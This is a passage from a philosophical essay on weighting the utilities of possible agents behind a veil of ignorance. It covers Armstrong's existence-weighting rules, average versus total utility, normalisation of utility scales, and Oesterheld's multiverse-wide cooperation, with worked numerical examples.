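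Another approach is to count only the agents that exist. Let Iᵢ be 1 if agent i exists and 0 if it doesn't. The agents then maximise the expected value of I₁u₁ + I₂u₂. Agent 1 can act only if it exists, so when it acts it knows that I₁ is 1 and gives agent 2 a probability q₁₂/q₁ of existing. This approach has no jump either, since a very unlikely agent contributes very little to the expected value. Armstrong also considers q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂, which discounts an unlikely agent twice, once because it may not exist and again through its weight.

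Suppose q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.1, and the two are independent, so that q₁₂ = 0.09. The table shows how much the other agent must gain before each agent will give up one unit of its own utility.

| What the agents maximise | Formula for agent 1 | Agent 1 (90% likely) | Agent 2 (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ | q₁/q₂ | 9 | 0.11 |
| I₁u₁ + I₂u₂ | q₁/q₁₂ | 10 | 1.11 |
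| q₁I₁u₁ + q₂I₂u₂ | q₁²/(q₂q₁₂) | 90 | 0.12 |

Under the second rule, agent 1 weights its own utility by 0.9 and agent 2's by 0.1, so it gives up one unit only if agent 2 receives more than 9. Agent 2 uses the same weights, so it gives up one unit whenever agent 1 receives more than a ninth of a unit. If agent 2, the unlikely agent, turns out to exist, it therefore spends most of its effort on agent 1's goals. Under the third rule, agent 2 counts its own utility in full and discounts agent 1's only slightly, because agent 1 is 90% likely to exist.

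The joint probability also matters. Suppose that exactly one of the agents will exist, still with chances of 90% and 10%. The second rule gives the same thresholds as before, 9 and 0.11. But q₁₂ is now zero, so under the third rule neither agent gives up anything. An agent whose values depended on a coin toss is in this position, because the agent with the other values doesn't exist. If it compromises with those values anyway, it must be counting the utility of an agent that never existed.

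The formula from the previous section, Σ pᵢuᵢ(π), covers both Armstrong's second and third rules. Own-world values apply only to worlds where someone holds them, which has the same effect as multiplying by Iᵢ. Cross-world values also apply to worlds where nobody holds them, as in q₁u₁ + q₂u₂. So the choice between the two rules depends partly on what the agents care about.

The two rules also respond differently when both agents become less likely. Suppose each exists independently with probability q, and that after an agent has given the other x units of help, the next small amount costs it x per unit. If only existing agents count, each gives help until the marginal cost reaches q. An existing agent therefore gives q units and has probability q of receiving q units in return, so halving q cuts the help it can expect to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". Treutlein finds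 roughly the same pattern when resources have square-root returns, but with logarithmic returns the gains from trade shrink more slowly.

If the agents maximise q₁u₁ + q₂u₂, the two weights are equal, so each agent gives 1 unit of help however small q is, which lowers its own utility by ½. Before either agent exists, the deal is worth q − ½q to each, which is always positive because an agent gives help only if it exists. Once an agent knows that it exists, the deal is worth q − ½, so it expects to lose whenever q is below one half. Armstrong doubts that a deal made before an agent existed binds it when it expects to lose.

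### Average or total utility

In Harsanyi's original argument too, it matters whether the observer is certain to exist when the arrangements contain different numbers of people. An observer who is certain to exist ranks the arrangements by average utility. Hammond got a ranking by total utility by including people who are never born and giving them a utility of zero.

De la Croix and Doepke (2021), in *A Soul's View of the Optimal Population Problem*, point out that the average rule also puts a value on non-existence, though less openly. Suppose two people have a utility of 2 each, and a third with a utility of 1 could be added without affecting them. Total utility would rise from 4 to 5, but the average would fall from 2 to 1.67. The average rule favours adding a person only if that person's utility is above the existing average, so it in effect values never being born at that average, while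 the total rule values it at zero. De la Croix and Doepke consider both values arbitrary, since nobody can learn by introspection what it is like never to have been born.

An observer who is certain to exist is indifferent to how many others exist. They would prefer a million people in torment at a utility of −99 to one person at −100, because their own torment would be slightly milder. This is hard to accept, and it suggests that guaranteeing the observer's existence makes the veil less impartial. But the total rule has its own problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion very good lives, the rule ranks some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living higher. An observer choosing on behalf of all possible people would accept those lives to have a better chance of existing.

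De la Croix and Doepke try to avoid valuing non-existence by imagining a fixed number of souls, each of which is born again from time to time. A smaller population then means a longer wait between lives. Let q now be a soul's chance of being alive in a given period, x̄ the average utility of a life, and d(q) the factor by which the soul discounts the future each period. Adding up all future lives gives

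q x̄ / (1 − d(q))

Take ten souls and the two populations from the earlier example, four people at 5 and two people at 8. Suppose a soul discounts by 10% for each period it spends alive. The ranking then depends on how it discounts the periods it spends waiting:

| Discount for a period of waiting | Four people at 5 | Two people at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 × 5/0.10 = 20 | 0.2 × 8/0.10 = 16 |
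| 5% | 0.4 × 5/0.07 = 28.6 | 0.2 × 8/0.06 = 26.7 |
| None | 0.4 × 5/0.04 = 50 | 0.2 × 8/0.02 = 80 |

The first row ranks populations by total utility and the last by average utility. De la Croix and Doepke favour something in between, and stress that you needn't believe in reincarnation to use the metaphor. The metaphor makes the missing value easier to think about. But they choose how souls discount by checking which conclusions about population seem right, so they rely on moral intuitions that don't come from the veil.

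An agent with goals about the world can avoid part of this problem. A paperclip-maximiser can score a universe in which it never exists by counting the paperclips. The problem returns if the agents maximise I₁u₁ + I₂u₂, because each agent's term is zero whenever that agent doesn't exist. Adding 100 to every value of u₂ doesn't change agent 2's preferences, but it adds 100 to the value of bringing agent 2 into existence. The rule is therefore safe only if nobody's choices affect who exists, or if the agents have some principled way to choose the zero point of each utility function.

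The average and total rules also give different odds of being each agent, for an agent that knows it exists but not which agent it is. In Armstrong's example, agents 1 and 2 exist with independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Agent 1 is therefore alone with probability 0.81, agent 2 is alone with probability 0.01, and both exist with probability 0.09. The total rule weights each possible agent by its probability of existing, so the odds of being agent 1 rather than agent 2 are 9 to 1. The average rule divides each world's probability equally among the agents in it. Agent 1 then gets 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855 and agent 2 gets 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so the odds are about 15.5 to 1. Gustafsson and Mogensen's argument for taking the chance event first supports the average rule's odds, at least for self-interested parties who maximise expected utility.

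### How much to forget, and whose prior to use

With cross-world values and even odds, Demski's machine makes rainbows everywhere, because they are worth 100 and puppies only 90. It would make puppies everywhere if their probability were above 100/190, or about 53%. Suppose the designers started with even odds and a survey then raised the probability of puppies to 60%. The machine would make only puppies if its prior included the survey, and only rainbows if it used the prior from before the survey.

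The agent could instead use a prior from further back, before its designers had narrowed its possible values down to two. That prior would also give weight to hundreds of other values, perhaps including a love of pain. Or the agent could forget nothing and give all the weight to the values it actually has. Calling an agent updateless doesn't tell us which of these priors it should use.

Treutlein's model shows how much can depend on forgetting a single fact. Each agent has a type, which includes its values, and learning its own type tells it something about the others. Someone who discovers that they love puppies might conclude that puppy-lovers are common. In a very large universe, what an agent does for itself in its own region hardly matters compared with what all the other agents do. A deal is therefore good for puppy-lovers if

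(share of other types) × (gain from their help) > (share of puppy-lovers) × (loss from helping them)

where the shares are what puppy-lovers expect after learning their own type. This version is for two types, and Treutlein's general condition adds up the gains from every other type.

Suppose both types are equally common under the prior, but each agent now expects 75% of other agents to share its values. If every agent gives up 1 unit so that the other type gains g, the deal is worthwhile only if 0.25g is more than 0.75, so g must be above 3. An agent that ignored what its own values suggest about other agents would use the prior's even split and accept any g above 1. If agents were certain that everyone shared their values, no trade would be possible.

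Agents that forget all their evidence may still have different priors. Harsanyi assumed a common prior in his later work on games where players have different information, but Mongin notes that Bayesians disagree about this assumption. Treutlein also assumes a common prior and lists relaxing that assumption as important future work. Without a common prior, two updateless agents could end up like Ann and Bob, who each gave themselves 90% of the weight and missed a deal that was good for both. Forgetting could make this worse, because shared evidence often brings the beliefs of people with different priors closer together.

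For a single machine, the prior is whatever its designers or training gave it. This determines the weights in practice, but it doesn't make them impartial. Designers who were confident from the start that people value puppies would have built a machine that gives rainbows little weight, even behind the veil.

### Copies and influence

Suppose the puppy world will contain three copies of the machine and the rainbow world only one, and the two worlds are equally likely. If the machine lists worlds, puppies get a weight of one half, and it makes rainbows everywhere. If it lists copies and treats them as equally likely, puppies get a weight of three quarters. Making puppies everywhere then scores 0.75 × 90 = 67.5 and making rainbows everywhere scores 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it makes puppies. The same ambiguity arises with Bob and Cara, who share a taste for bread.

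Whether to count each copy of an agent separately depends on what the copies want. If three copies each care about their own welfare, there are three lives that can go well or badly, and Harsanyi's reasoning supports counting each of them. If all three want a universe full of puppies, they share one goal, and running more copies doesn't make it more likely that people value puppies. Counting each copy would also give agents a reason to copy themselves to increase the weight of their goals, which would be odd.

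Copies also matter in Treutlein's model because a type with more agents can do more to help the others. This gives the others a reason to cooperate with that type, but it doesn't show that the type's goals deserve more weight behind the veil.

Similarly, an agent's influence doesn't affect pᵢ, the probability of being that agent in Σ pᵢuᵢ(π). Imagine a thousand agents who each want statues for themselves but can't build anything, and one agent who wants a garden and owns all the land and tools. An observer with an equal chance of being any of them would use nearly everything for statues, if the utilities were comparable. The gardener wouldn't agree to this as a trade, since the others have nothing to give in return. Owning the land and tools gives the gardener more ways to help, but it would increase the gardener's weight only if the weights came from bargaining.

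Weighting agents by their influence could systematically favour some values over others. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that powerful beings may tend to preserve themselves, keep their values and acquire resources, since otherwise they would probably not have become powerful. The commenter was unsure what followed from this. If this is true, the weighting would favour values that help their holders gain power, even if few agents held them.

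## Putting different agents' utilities on one scale

In Σ pᵢuᵢ, the unit of each utility function matters as much as the odds. Multiplying every number in uᵢ by ten has the same effect as making agent i ten times as likely relative to the others. With cross-world values and even odds, Demski's machine preferred rainbows to puppies by 100 to 90. If its designers had written the puppy value in units half the size, puppies would be worth 180 and the machine would make puppies everywhere, even though the puppy-lovers and their probability were unchanged.

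Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives an example in which three players own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes them equally. If s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla that a player gets, their utilities could be s + 2v, 4s + v and s + v. But 400s + 100v describes player 2's tastes just as well as 4s + v, since it leads to the same choices. The table shows who gets the cake if the players maximise their total utility.

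| How player 2's utility is written | Strawberry goes to | Vanilla goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 4s + v | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| 400s + 100v | Player 2 | Player 2 |

Player 3 gets nothing in either case, but would get everything if we used 4s + v for player 2 and wrote player 3's utility as 10s + 10v. Giving every utility function the same weight, as Harsanyi proposed, therefore doesn't avoid having to choose weights. Oesterheld points out that choosing the scale of a utility function is the same as choosing its weight.

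### Harsanyi's causal account

Harsanyi took the exchange rate between people's utilities from the observer's extended preferences. Suppose you have an even chance of being Ann or Bob, and you don't mind whether both get wine or both get bread. Then you are treating Ann's gain from having wine instead of bread as equal to Bob's gain from having bread instead of wine. To explain why other observers would use the same rate, Harsanyi assumed that people are fundamentally alike, which he called the similarity postulate. *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008) describes this as everyone sharing a single utility function v(x, R), where x is a person's situation and R stands for the causes of that person's tastes. Harsanyi thought that psychological laws determine this function.

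The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of the same book, thinks this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose R₁ is an upbringing among winegrowers and R₂ is one among bakers. Psychological laws might predict that people with R₁ prefer wine and people with R₂ prefer bread, and even which gambles each group would accept. But these predictions stay the same if you multiply every utility for R₂ by ten, so the laws don't determine how the two groups' utilities compare.

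Harsanyi could include the causes of people's preferences among the things they have preferences about, but Broome sees no reason why people would agree about those either. Broome would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's, and he expects many economists to prefer the opposite. If their star signs caused this difference, knowing that wouldn't make him and the economists want the same life, whether or not they cared about star signs. They would agree if all the same causes had acted on them, but different causes have. Harsanyi sometimes seems to have imagined an observer shaped only by human nature, but Broome considers it a fantasy that such an observer would have any preferences.

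Mongin used the example of the banker and the shoemaker to argue that predicting satisfaction is different from having a preference. He also tries to repair Harsanyi's argument by suggesting that the observers' extended preferences may have causes too. Anyone who knew those causes could predict which life the banker and the shoemaker would each rather lead. But even if everyone agreed on both predictions, the two men's preferences may still differ.

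Harsanyi treated a practical case differently. To compare the utility he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat, he would ask how much he would enjoy the boat if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill. Broome points out that Harsanyi here first estimates how much good the boat does the friend and only then forms a preference. The amount of good must therefore exist independently of the preference. In his later work, Harsanyi did interpret utilities as amounts of satisfaction.

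Satisfaction would provide a common scale if it were a single quantity. The economist Robert Sugden, in the same collection, doubts that pleasure is a single quantity. Nobody has come close to finding a single scale for it, and given what neuroscience tells us about the brain, he finds it incredible that the mind records all pleasures on one scale. Anyone who wants to measure satisfaction has to answer a similar doubt.

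The game theorist Ken Binmore later tried to rescue extended preferences. He imagines people regularly negotiating in pairs behind an imaginary veil and copying the attitudes of those who do well. Over time, he argues, everyone comes to make the same interpersonal comparisons. Surprisingly, although everybody may prefer sunshine to rain, people will come to treat this preference as stronger in someone with a lot of bargaining power. Maximising total utility then gives powerful people the largest share, just as a free-for-all would.

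Broome objects that Binmore at most explains what people will come to believe and gives no reason to think they will be right. Binmore's scale is also a problem for someone designing a compromise, because it reintroduces the bargaining power that the veil is supposed to prevent people from using.

### Do vNM utilities measure well-being?

Amartya Sen raised another objection in 1976, which the economist John Weymark later made precise. It applies even if we know the right exchange rate between Ann's units and Bob's. Adding up people's vNM utilities is utilitarian only if those numbers measure well-being, and the vNM theorem shows only that they represent each person's choices under risk.

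Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that each person's well-being is the cube of their vNM utility. Suppose one arrangement gives Ann and Bob vNM utilities of 2 each, and another gives them 3 and 0. The observer adds up vNM utilities, so she prefers the first arrangement, by 4 to 3. A utilitarian adds up well-being, which is 8 and 8 in the first arrangement and 27 and 0 in the second, and so prefers the second, by 27 to 16.

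John Roemer, an economist who accepts the objection, argues from a similar example that Harsanyi's observer is not a utilitarian. Alicia cares only about her own welfare, and receiving an amount of cash x gives her a welfare of √x. She is usually gloomy but perks up when she faces a lottery, so a lottery gives her a welfare equal to the square root of the average prize. For a coin toss between 100 and nothing, this is √50, or about 7.1, although the two prizes would give her 10 and 0. Since she always prefers the lottery with the highest average prize, her vNM utility for cash is simply x. Bogdan is exactly like her. Suppose the observer can give Alicia 100 and Bogdan nothing, or give them 49 each:

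| | 100 for Alicia, 0 for Bogdan | 49 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average vNM utility | 50 | 49 |
| Average welfare | 5 | 7 |

The observer chooses the unequal division and a utilitarian chooses the equal one. No change of weights would make the observer choose the equal division, because one of the two people must have at least half the weight, and the observer would rather give that person 100 than give each of them 49.

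Alicia's excitement is arguably part of what happens to her, which would make winning 100 on a coin toss a different outcome from being handed 100. If the outcomes included her excitement, her vNM utilities might match her welfare after all. But the vNM axioms don't guarantee that other people's utilities match their welfare.

Broome has a more general reply. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C, and you are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of C. If you take the lottery, the loss from B to C is twice as likely as the gain from B to A. Since you are willing to accept those odds, it is natural to say that you prefer A to B twice as strongly as you prefer B to C. Broome compares this to weighing things on a pair of scales, where two one-pound objects balance one two-pound object. You could measure objects by the cube of their weight instead,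 but that would be less natural.

Broome grants that this choice doesn't follow from preferences alone. But he doubts that we have a clear idea of amounts of good until we construct one, and he thinks a utilitarian may construct it this way. Roemer stipulates that Alicia's welfare is √x, and Broome would ask what makes that the right number. Weymark replies that naturalness is a reason to choose a scale for describing behaviour, but not for deciding what people ought to do. This objection seems fair, because Broome's choice of scale affects who gets what.

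Another reply treats strength of preference as a basic fact about a person, which we don't have to infer from gambles. Mongin notes that with suitable axioms about strength, only vNM functions would represent a person's preferences correctly. Hosoya's *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with a later theorem that uses sums of strengths of preference instead of vNM utilities. If both theorems hold for the same society, and every combination of individual utility levels is possible, then each person's vNM scale and strength-of-preference scale must be the same, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

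To see why, suppose society counts a vNM unit equally for Ann and Bob. It is then indifferent to lowering Bob from 1 to 0 in order to raise Ann by one unit, whether from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. If society also adds up strengths of preference, Ann's preference for each step must be as strong as Bob's preference for avoiding his loss, so her preferences for the two steps are equally strong.

This result seems to support Harsanyi, but Hosoya is suspicious of it. Choices between gambles seem unrelated to strengths of preference, so harmless assumptions shouldn't force the two to agree. Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it appears. Even if the two scales do coincide, each person's scale still has its own arbitrary unit.

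An updateless agent may not need its utility numbers to measure well-being. According to decision theory, it should maximise expected vNM utility whatever that utility is about, and a paperclip-maximiser may not have any well-being. The Sen–Weymark objection matters if the agent compromises because it cares how well other lives go, but not if it only wants to satisfy the values it might have had. Even then, it needs an exchange rate between the different utility functions.

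### Agents with nothing in common

The similarity postulate is somewhat plausible for human beings, who share most of their biology, but not at all plausible for a paperclip-maximiser and a lollipop-maximiser that arose in different worlds. These two agents have no common psychology from which to derive v(x, R), and perhaps neither feels satisfaction.

A similar problem arises for value hypotheses and moral theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider halving average well-being to quadruple the population. This doubles total well-being, so it is right if we should maximise the total and wrong if we should maximise the average. Suppose you aren't sure which theory is right. Is doing it a worse mistake under the average theory than not doing it is under the total theory? It is hard to see what could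 count as evidence either way, and several philosophers have concluded that such comparisons are always or nearly always impossible.

Oesterheld suggested extracting every agent's utility function with the same procedure and accepting whatever units result. This might be fair enough if nobody designed the procedure to favour anyone and nobody yet knows whom it will favour. The idea suits the veil of ignorance well. But many such procedures could exist, each producing different units, and we would need a reason to choose one.

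### Equalising the range

A simple way to get comparable units is range normalisation, or the zero-one rule, which gives each agent's worst option a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. It gives the same result for 4s + v and 400s + 100v, because dividing by the range removes the factor of 100. Sen pointed out that other rules are just as even-handed. One such rule sets the worst option to 0 and makes the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Suppose there are three options, and Ann likes two of them equally while Bob likes only one. Range normalisation makes each liked option worth 1 to the person who likes it, whereas Sen's alternative makes Ann's two worth ½ each and Bob's worth 1.

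Oesterheld tests range normalisation on two equally powerful agents. The first cares far more about bringing about one state, which is hardly ever attainable, than about anything else. The second sorts all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect its chances of getting a good one. For example, suppose that 99 out of every 100 decisions are ordinary. In an ordinary decision, the agents choose between an option worth 0.01 to the first agent and an option worth 1 to the second. In the remaining decision, they choose between the first agent's favourite state, worth 1 to it, and an option worth 1 to the second. Each option is worth 0 to the other agent.

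These utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not change them. The second agent gets its way in all 99 ordinary decisions, and the rare decision is a tie. Oesterheld concludes that the first agent may have no reason to accept the compromise. He raises the same objection to a compromise that gives equal weight to a beggar and a millionaire, because the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little in return.

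These would be good objections to a trade, but they are weaker behind the veil, where an observer with an even chance of being the beggar or the millionaire might welcome the arrangement. Still, the first example reveals a more general weakness, which is that the range depends only on the best and worst options, however unlikely they are. If the first agent's favourite state came up once in a million decisions instead of once in a hundred, its ordinary preferences would still count for only 0.01, but if the state were impossible, they would count for 1.

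Range normalisation also doesn't work for an agent whose utilities have no upper limit. One example is a paperclip-maximiser that values every extra paperclip equally, if there is no limit to how many paperclips there could be.

### Equalising the variance

Variance normalisation uses each agent's utilities for all the options. An agent's variance is the average squared distance of its utilities from their mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation gives every agent a variance of 1.

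In the numerical example, each of the 100 decisions has two options. If all 200 options count equally, the standard deviation of utility is about 0.07 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The table shows what is at stake for each agent.

| | Ordinary decision: first agent | Ordinary decision: second agent | Rare decision: first agent | Rare decision: second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
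| Equal variances | 0.14 | 2 | 14.2 | 2 |

The second agent still gets its way in ordinary decisions, but the first agent now clearly wins the one it cares about.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for this method in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). As Oesterheld reports the result, under certain assumptions it is the only method that gives every party to a compromise the same voting power. With two agents, each agent's utilities, after subtracting their mean, can be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate for each option. The agent's standard deviation determines the arrow's length, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the agents disagree. Adding the utilities means adding the arrows. The sum points halfway between the two arrows if they have the same length, and closer to the longer one otherwise.

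MacAskill and colleagues compare several ways of equalising the spread of utilities, and look for the one that gives every theory an "equal say". They define "equal say" precisely in two ways. Equalising the variance follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions, but equalising the range follows under only one, so they tentatively favour variance. Their case depends on which assumptions seem natural, but it answers Sen's complaint that the choice between even-handed rules is arbitrary.

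### Which options count

Both methods depend on the set of options. If we leave the rare decision out of the example, the first agent's utilities are 0.01 and 0, and the second agent's are 1 and 0. Either method then makes the stakes equal, so every ordinary decision is a tie. How much influence the first agent has over ordinary decisions therefore depends on whether the set includes a state that it can rarely bring about.

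One possibility is to normalise separately for each decision, using only the options available at the time. MacAskill and colleagues call this a narrow method and show that it leads to choices that run in a circle. You can see why from a case with three people and three options:

- Ann prefers wine to bread and bread to cake.
- Bob prefers bread to cake and cake to wine.
- Cara prefers cake to wine and wine to bread.

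When only two options are available, equalising the spread of each agent's utilities gives everyone the same gap between the options, so the option preferred by the majority wins. In pairwise choices, wine therefore beats bread, bread beats cake, and cake beats wine.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer a broad method, which uses one scale for all the decisions the agent might face and weights each decision by its prior probability. This method suits an updateless agent well, because such an agent already has a prior and considers all its possible decisions together. But the prior then determines the scale as well as the odds of each set of values. Two agents with different priors could agree on those odds and still disagree about the compromise, because they expect to face different decisions.

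Putting utilities on one scale can also remove differences that previously decided which policy was best. Suppose the options are Demski's four policies, counted equally. With cross-world values, the rainbow value assigns 200 to making rainbows everywhere, 0 to making puppies everywhere, and 100 to each of the other two policies. The puppy value assigns them 0, 180 and 90. After either kind of normalisation, the two values have equal stakes. The machine is then indifferent between all four policies at even odds, and at any other odds it makes whichever humans are more likely to value. Its earlier preference for rainbows depended on the assumption that 100 on the rainbow scale is more than 90 on the puppy scale.

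Whether that assumption was wrong depends on whether a puppy matters as much to a puppy-lover as a rainbow does to a rainbow-lover. Puppies are harder to make, so a universe contains fewer of them. If each puppy and each rainbow matter equally, more is at stake for the rainbow-lovers, and normalising hides this. But we can't establish that they matter equally from either group's preferences.

### What the veil requires of a scale

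A scale for use behind the veil must preserve each agent's choices between lotteries, so it can change only the zero and unit of that agent's vNM utilities. It must not depend on which of the equivalent utility functions is used to represent an agent. Agents who need to settle on the same compromise must be able to reach the same scale, whatever values they turn out to have. A unit should also count equally for every agent, because the observer wants to know how much is at stake in being each one.

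Variance normalisation fails the last of these requirements. Suppose some decisions determine whether Ann has a mild headache or no pain, and equally many determine whether Bob is in agony or has no pain. Normalising makes Ann's headache count as much as Bob's agony, but an observer who might be either of them would give the only painkiller to Bob. Normalising gives each person an equal say, which is reasonable to want from a vote but isn't the aim of Harsanyi's observer.

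| Candidate | Unaffected by how the numbers are written | Same for all observers | A unit matters equally for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities added as they stand | No | No | No |
| One observer's extended preferences | Yes | No | Yes, in that observer's judgement |
| Amounts of satisfaction | Yes | Yes, if anyone can measure them | Only for agents that feel satisfaction |
| Broad range normalisation | Yes | Yes, given the same set of options | No |
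| Broad variance normalisation | Yes | Yes, given the same prior | No |

Satisfaction comes closest to a common scale for human beings, provided that their vNM utilities also track it. That requires an answer to Sen and Weymark's objection and a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from their preferences.

A single agent doesn't need an exchange rate between utilities that other agents share. It can get its own by going back to an earlier set of preferences, as Ngo proposed, if those preferences cover what it would be like to end up with each set of values. An agent that has no such preferences, or that has to agree on a compromise with very different agents, could fall back on variance normalisation if it accepts equal influence as a substitute for equal stakes. Instead of adding utilities, it could also use a bargaining rule that needs no common scale, such as the one that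 *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies to moral theories.

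## Fixing the weights before or after the agent learns its position

Once agents know their positions, each can tell which weights would favour it, so even agents with a common scale may fail to agree. They could instead fix the weights before anyone learns anything, as Harsanyi's observer does, or look for weights that benefit everyone given what they already know. Oesterheld considers both approaches, and his examples show that the resulting weights depend on when the agents calculate them.

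### Equal weights or equal gains

Oesterheld's agents live far apart and can't communicate, but they reason in similar ways. He wants them to use impartial weights, because agents who favour themselves miss deals that would benefit them all, as Ann and Bob did when each gave their own utility 90% of the weight.

Oesterheld first considers Harsanyi's equal weights. People in an original position, who don't know where in the universe they will live or what resources they will have, could reasonably accept equal weights. Oesterheld adds that updatelessness gives the argument "some additional appeal", because an updateless agent decides from a similar perspective. He doesn't develop the remark and goes on to look for a different rule.

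His two reasons are that there is no common scale and that some agents would be better off without the compromise, as in his example of the beggar and the millionaire. For illustration, suppose the millionaire has 98 units of resources, the beggar has 2, and spending r units on someone's wishes gives that person a utility of √r.

| | Millionaire | Beggar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 9.90 | 1.41 | 5.66 |
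| Equal weights (50 units spent on each) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Equal weights raise the average, but the millionaire, who knows who she is, would lose 2.83.

Oesterheld therefore proposes that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. In the simplest version, agent i's gain is

E[uᵢ | compromise] − E[uᵢ | no compromise]

The beggar can't do anything for the millionaire that the millionaire couldn't do as cheaply herself, so no compromise benefits both. The only way to give them equal gains without wasting resources is to leave things as they are, which amounts to giving the millionaire's utility seven times the weight of the beggar's.

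Oesterheld considers this proposal underspecified. It isn't clear that an agent should compare a full compromise with no compromise, rather than with one that everyone but that agent joins. Another problem is that an agent's joining may do little more for its goals if others who share them have already joined. He therefore suggests making gains proportional to the resources that each set of values contributes.

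Equalizing gains also requires a common scale, but a mistake about the scale does less harm here because it affects only how the agents divide the gains, and everyone still gets something. Sometimes no suitable weights exist. For the three cake owners in the previous section, maximizing any weighted sum gives each flavor entirely to one player, so unless there is a tie, at least one player gets no cake.

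### The remote-controlled cake maker

An agent's expected gain depends on what it knows. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will control a distant machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but not both. If s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla an agent receives, agent 1's utility is 2s + v and agent 2's is s + 2v. On day one neither knows the flavour, and we can suppose both are equally likely. On day two they learn the flavour, and each presses one of two buttons. The first button sends 1 unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. They can't communicate, but they think so alike that they will adopt the same rule.

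Suppose the machine makes vanilla. Without a compromise, each agent sends itself 1 unit, which is worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2.

If the agents maximise u₁ + u₂, agent 1 sends its cake to agent 2, because keeping it would add 1 to the sum and sending it adds 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Agent 2 keeps its own cake, because that adds 2 and sending it would add only 1.2. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 units of cake, which give it a utility of 4.4, and agent 1 gets nothing.

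Equal weights look less neutral once both agents know that agent 2 will get all the benefit. Oesterheld suggests that on day two it may be more natural to maximise 2u₁ + u₂. Variance normalisation gives the same weights, because the same amounts of vanilla are at stake for both agents and each unit adds twice as much to u₂ as to u₁. With these weights, either agent adds 2 to the sum by keeping its cake and 2.4 by sending it. Both therefore send their cake, and each gets 1.2 units, worth 1.2 to agent 1 and 2.4 to agent 2.

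If the machine makes strawberry, the two agents swap places.

| Rule | Utilities of agents 1 and 2 if strawberry | Utilities of agents 1 and 2 if vanilla | Expected utility of each on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Reset the weights on day two | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Fix equal weights on day one and keep them | 4.4 and 0 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 |

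On day one, both agents prefer to fix equal weights and keep them. The agent that turns out to be unlucky then gets nothing, when it could have had 1 without a compromise or 1.2 if they had both reset the weights. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit themselves on day one despite this risk. (Whether the unlucky agent still has a reason to comply on day two is a further question.)

Neither agent has to compare its utility with the other's to reach this conclusion, because each prefers 2.2 to 1.8 by its own utility function. The exact weights don't matter much either, since the agents would follow the same plan if they counted u₁ anywhere between 0.6 and about 1.67 times as much as u₂.

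One can consistently reject equal weights because the millionaire would lose and accept them for an agent that ends up with no cake. The millionaire already knows she is rich, while neither cake agent knew the flavour on day one. If she and the beggar each compared the rules without knowing whether they would have 98 units or 2, both would expect 7.07 with equal weights and 5.66 without a compromise, so equal weights would give them equal gains. Someone who asks for equal gains therefore still has to decide how much the agents should forget before they calculate their gains.

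In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) considered a group that will face one of several problems, depending on a chance event. A rule for choosing outcomes is linear if the members can expect the same utilities whether they apply it before or after the event. Myerson proved that if a linear rule is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for some members and worse for none, it must maximise a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem.

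In the cake maker example, if the agents reset the weights on day two, each can expect 1.8. A linear rule applied on day one would therefore also have to give them 1.8 each, even though 2.2 each was possible.

Myerson's result doesn't determine the weights. If the agents always counted u₁ double, whatever the flavour, agent 1 would expect 2.8 and agent 2 only 1.2, less than the 1.5 it gets without a compromise. This rule still satisfies Myerson's conditions if it breaks ties suitably. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) shows that for two people, the rules that meet the conditions are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum and break ties in an egalitarian way.

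### How early is early enough?

Oesterheld doubts that the weights would change much once the agents had considered a few basic facts. To learn that a compromise was bad for your values overall, you would need reliable knowledge about the whole universe, including which decisions distant agents face. But he thinks any information that would shift the weights could be harmful, and that it would be important to persuade people to become updateless before they encounter it.

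Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* is more sceptical. (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for this kind of cooperation.) It uses the example of two brothers sharing a pizza to show why an early agreement is appealing. One brother is hungrier and likes pizza more, but it could easily have been the other. If they had made a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, they might have agreed to give that brother more instead of always taking half each.

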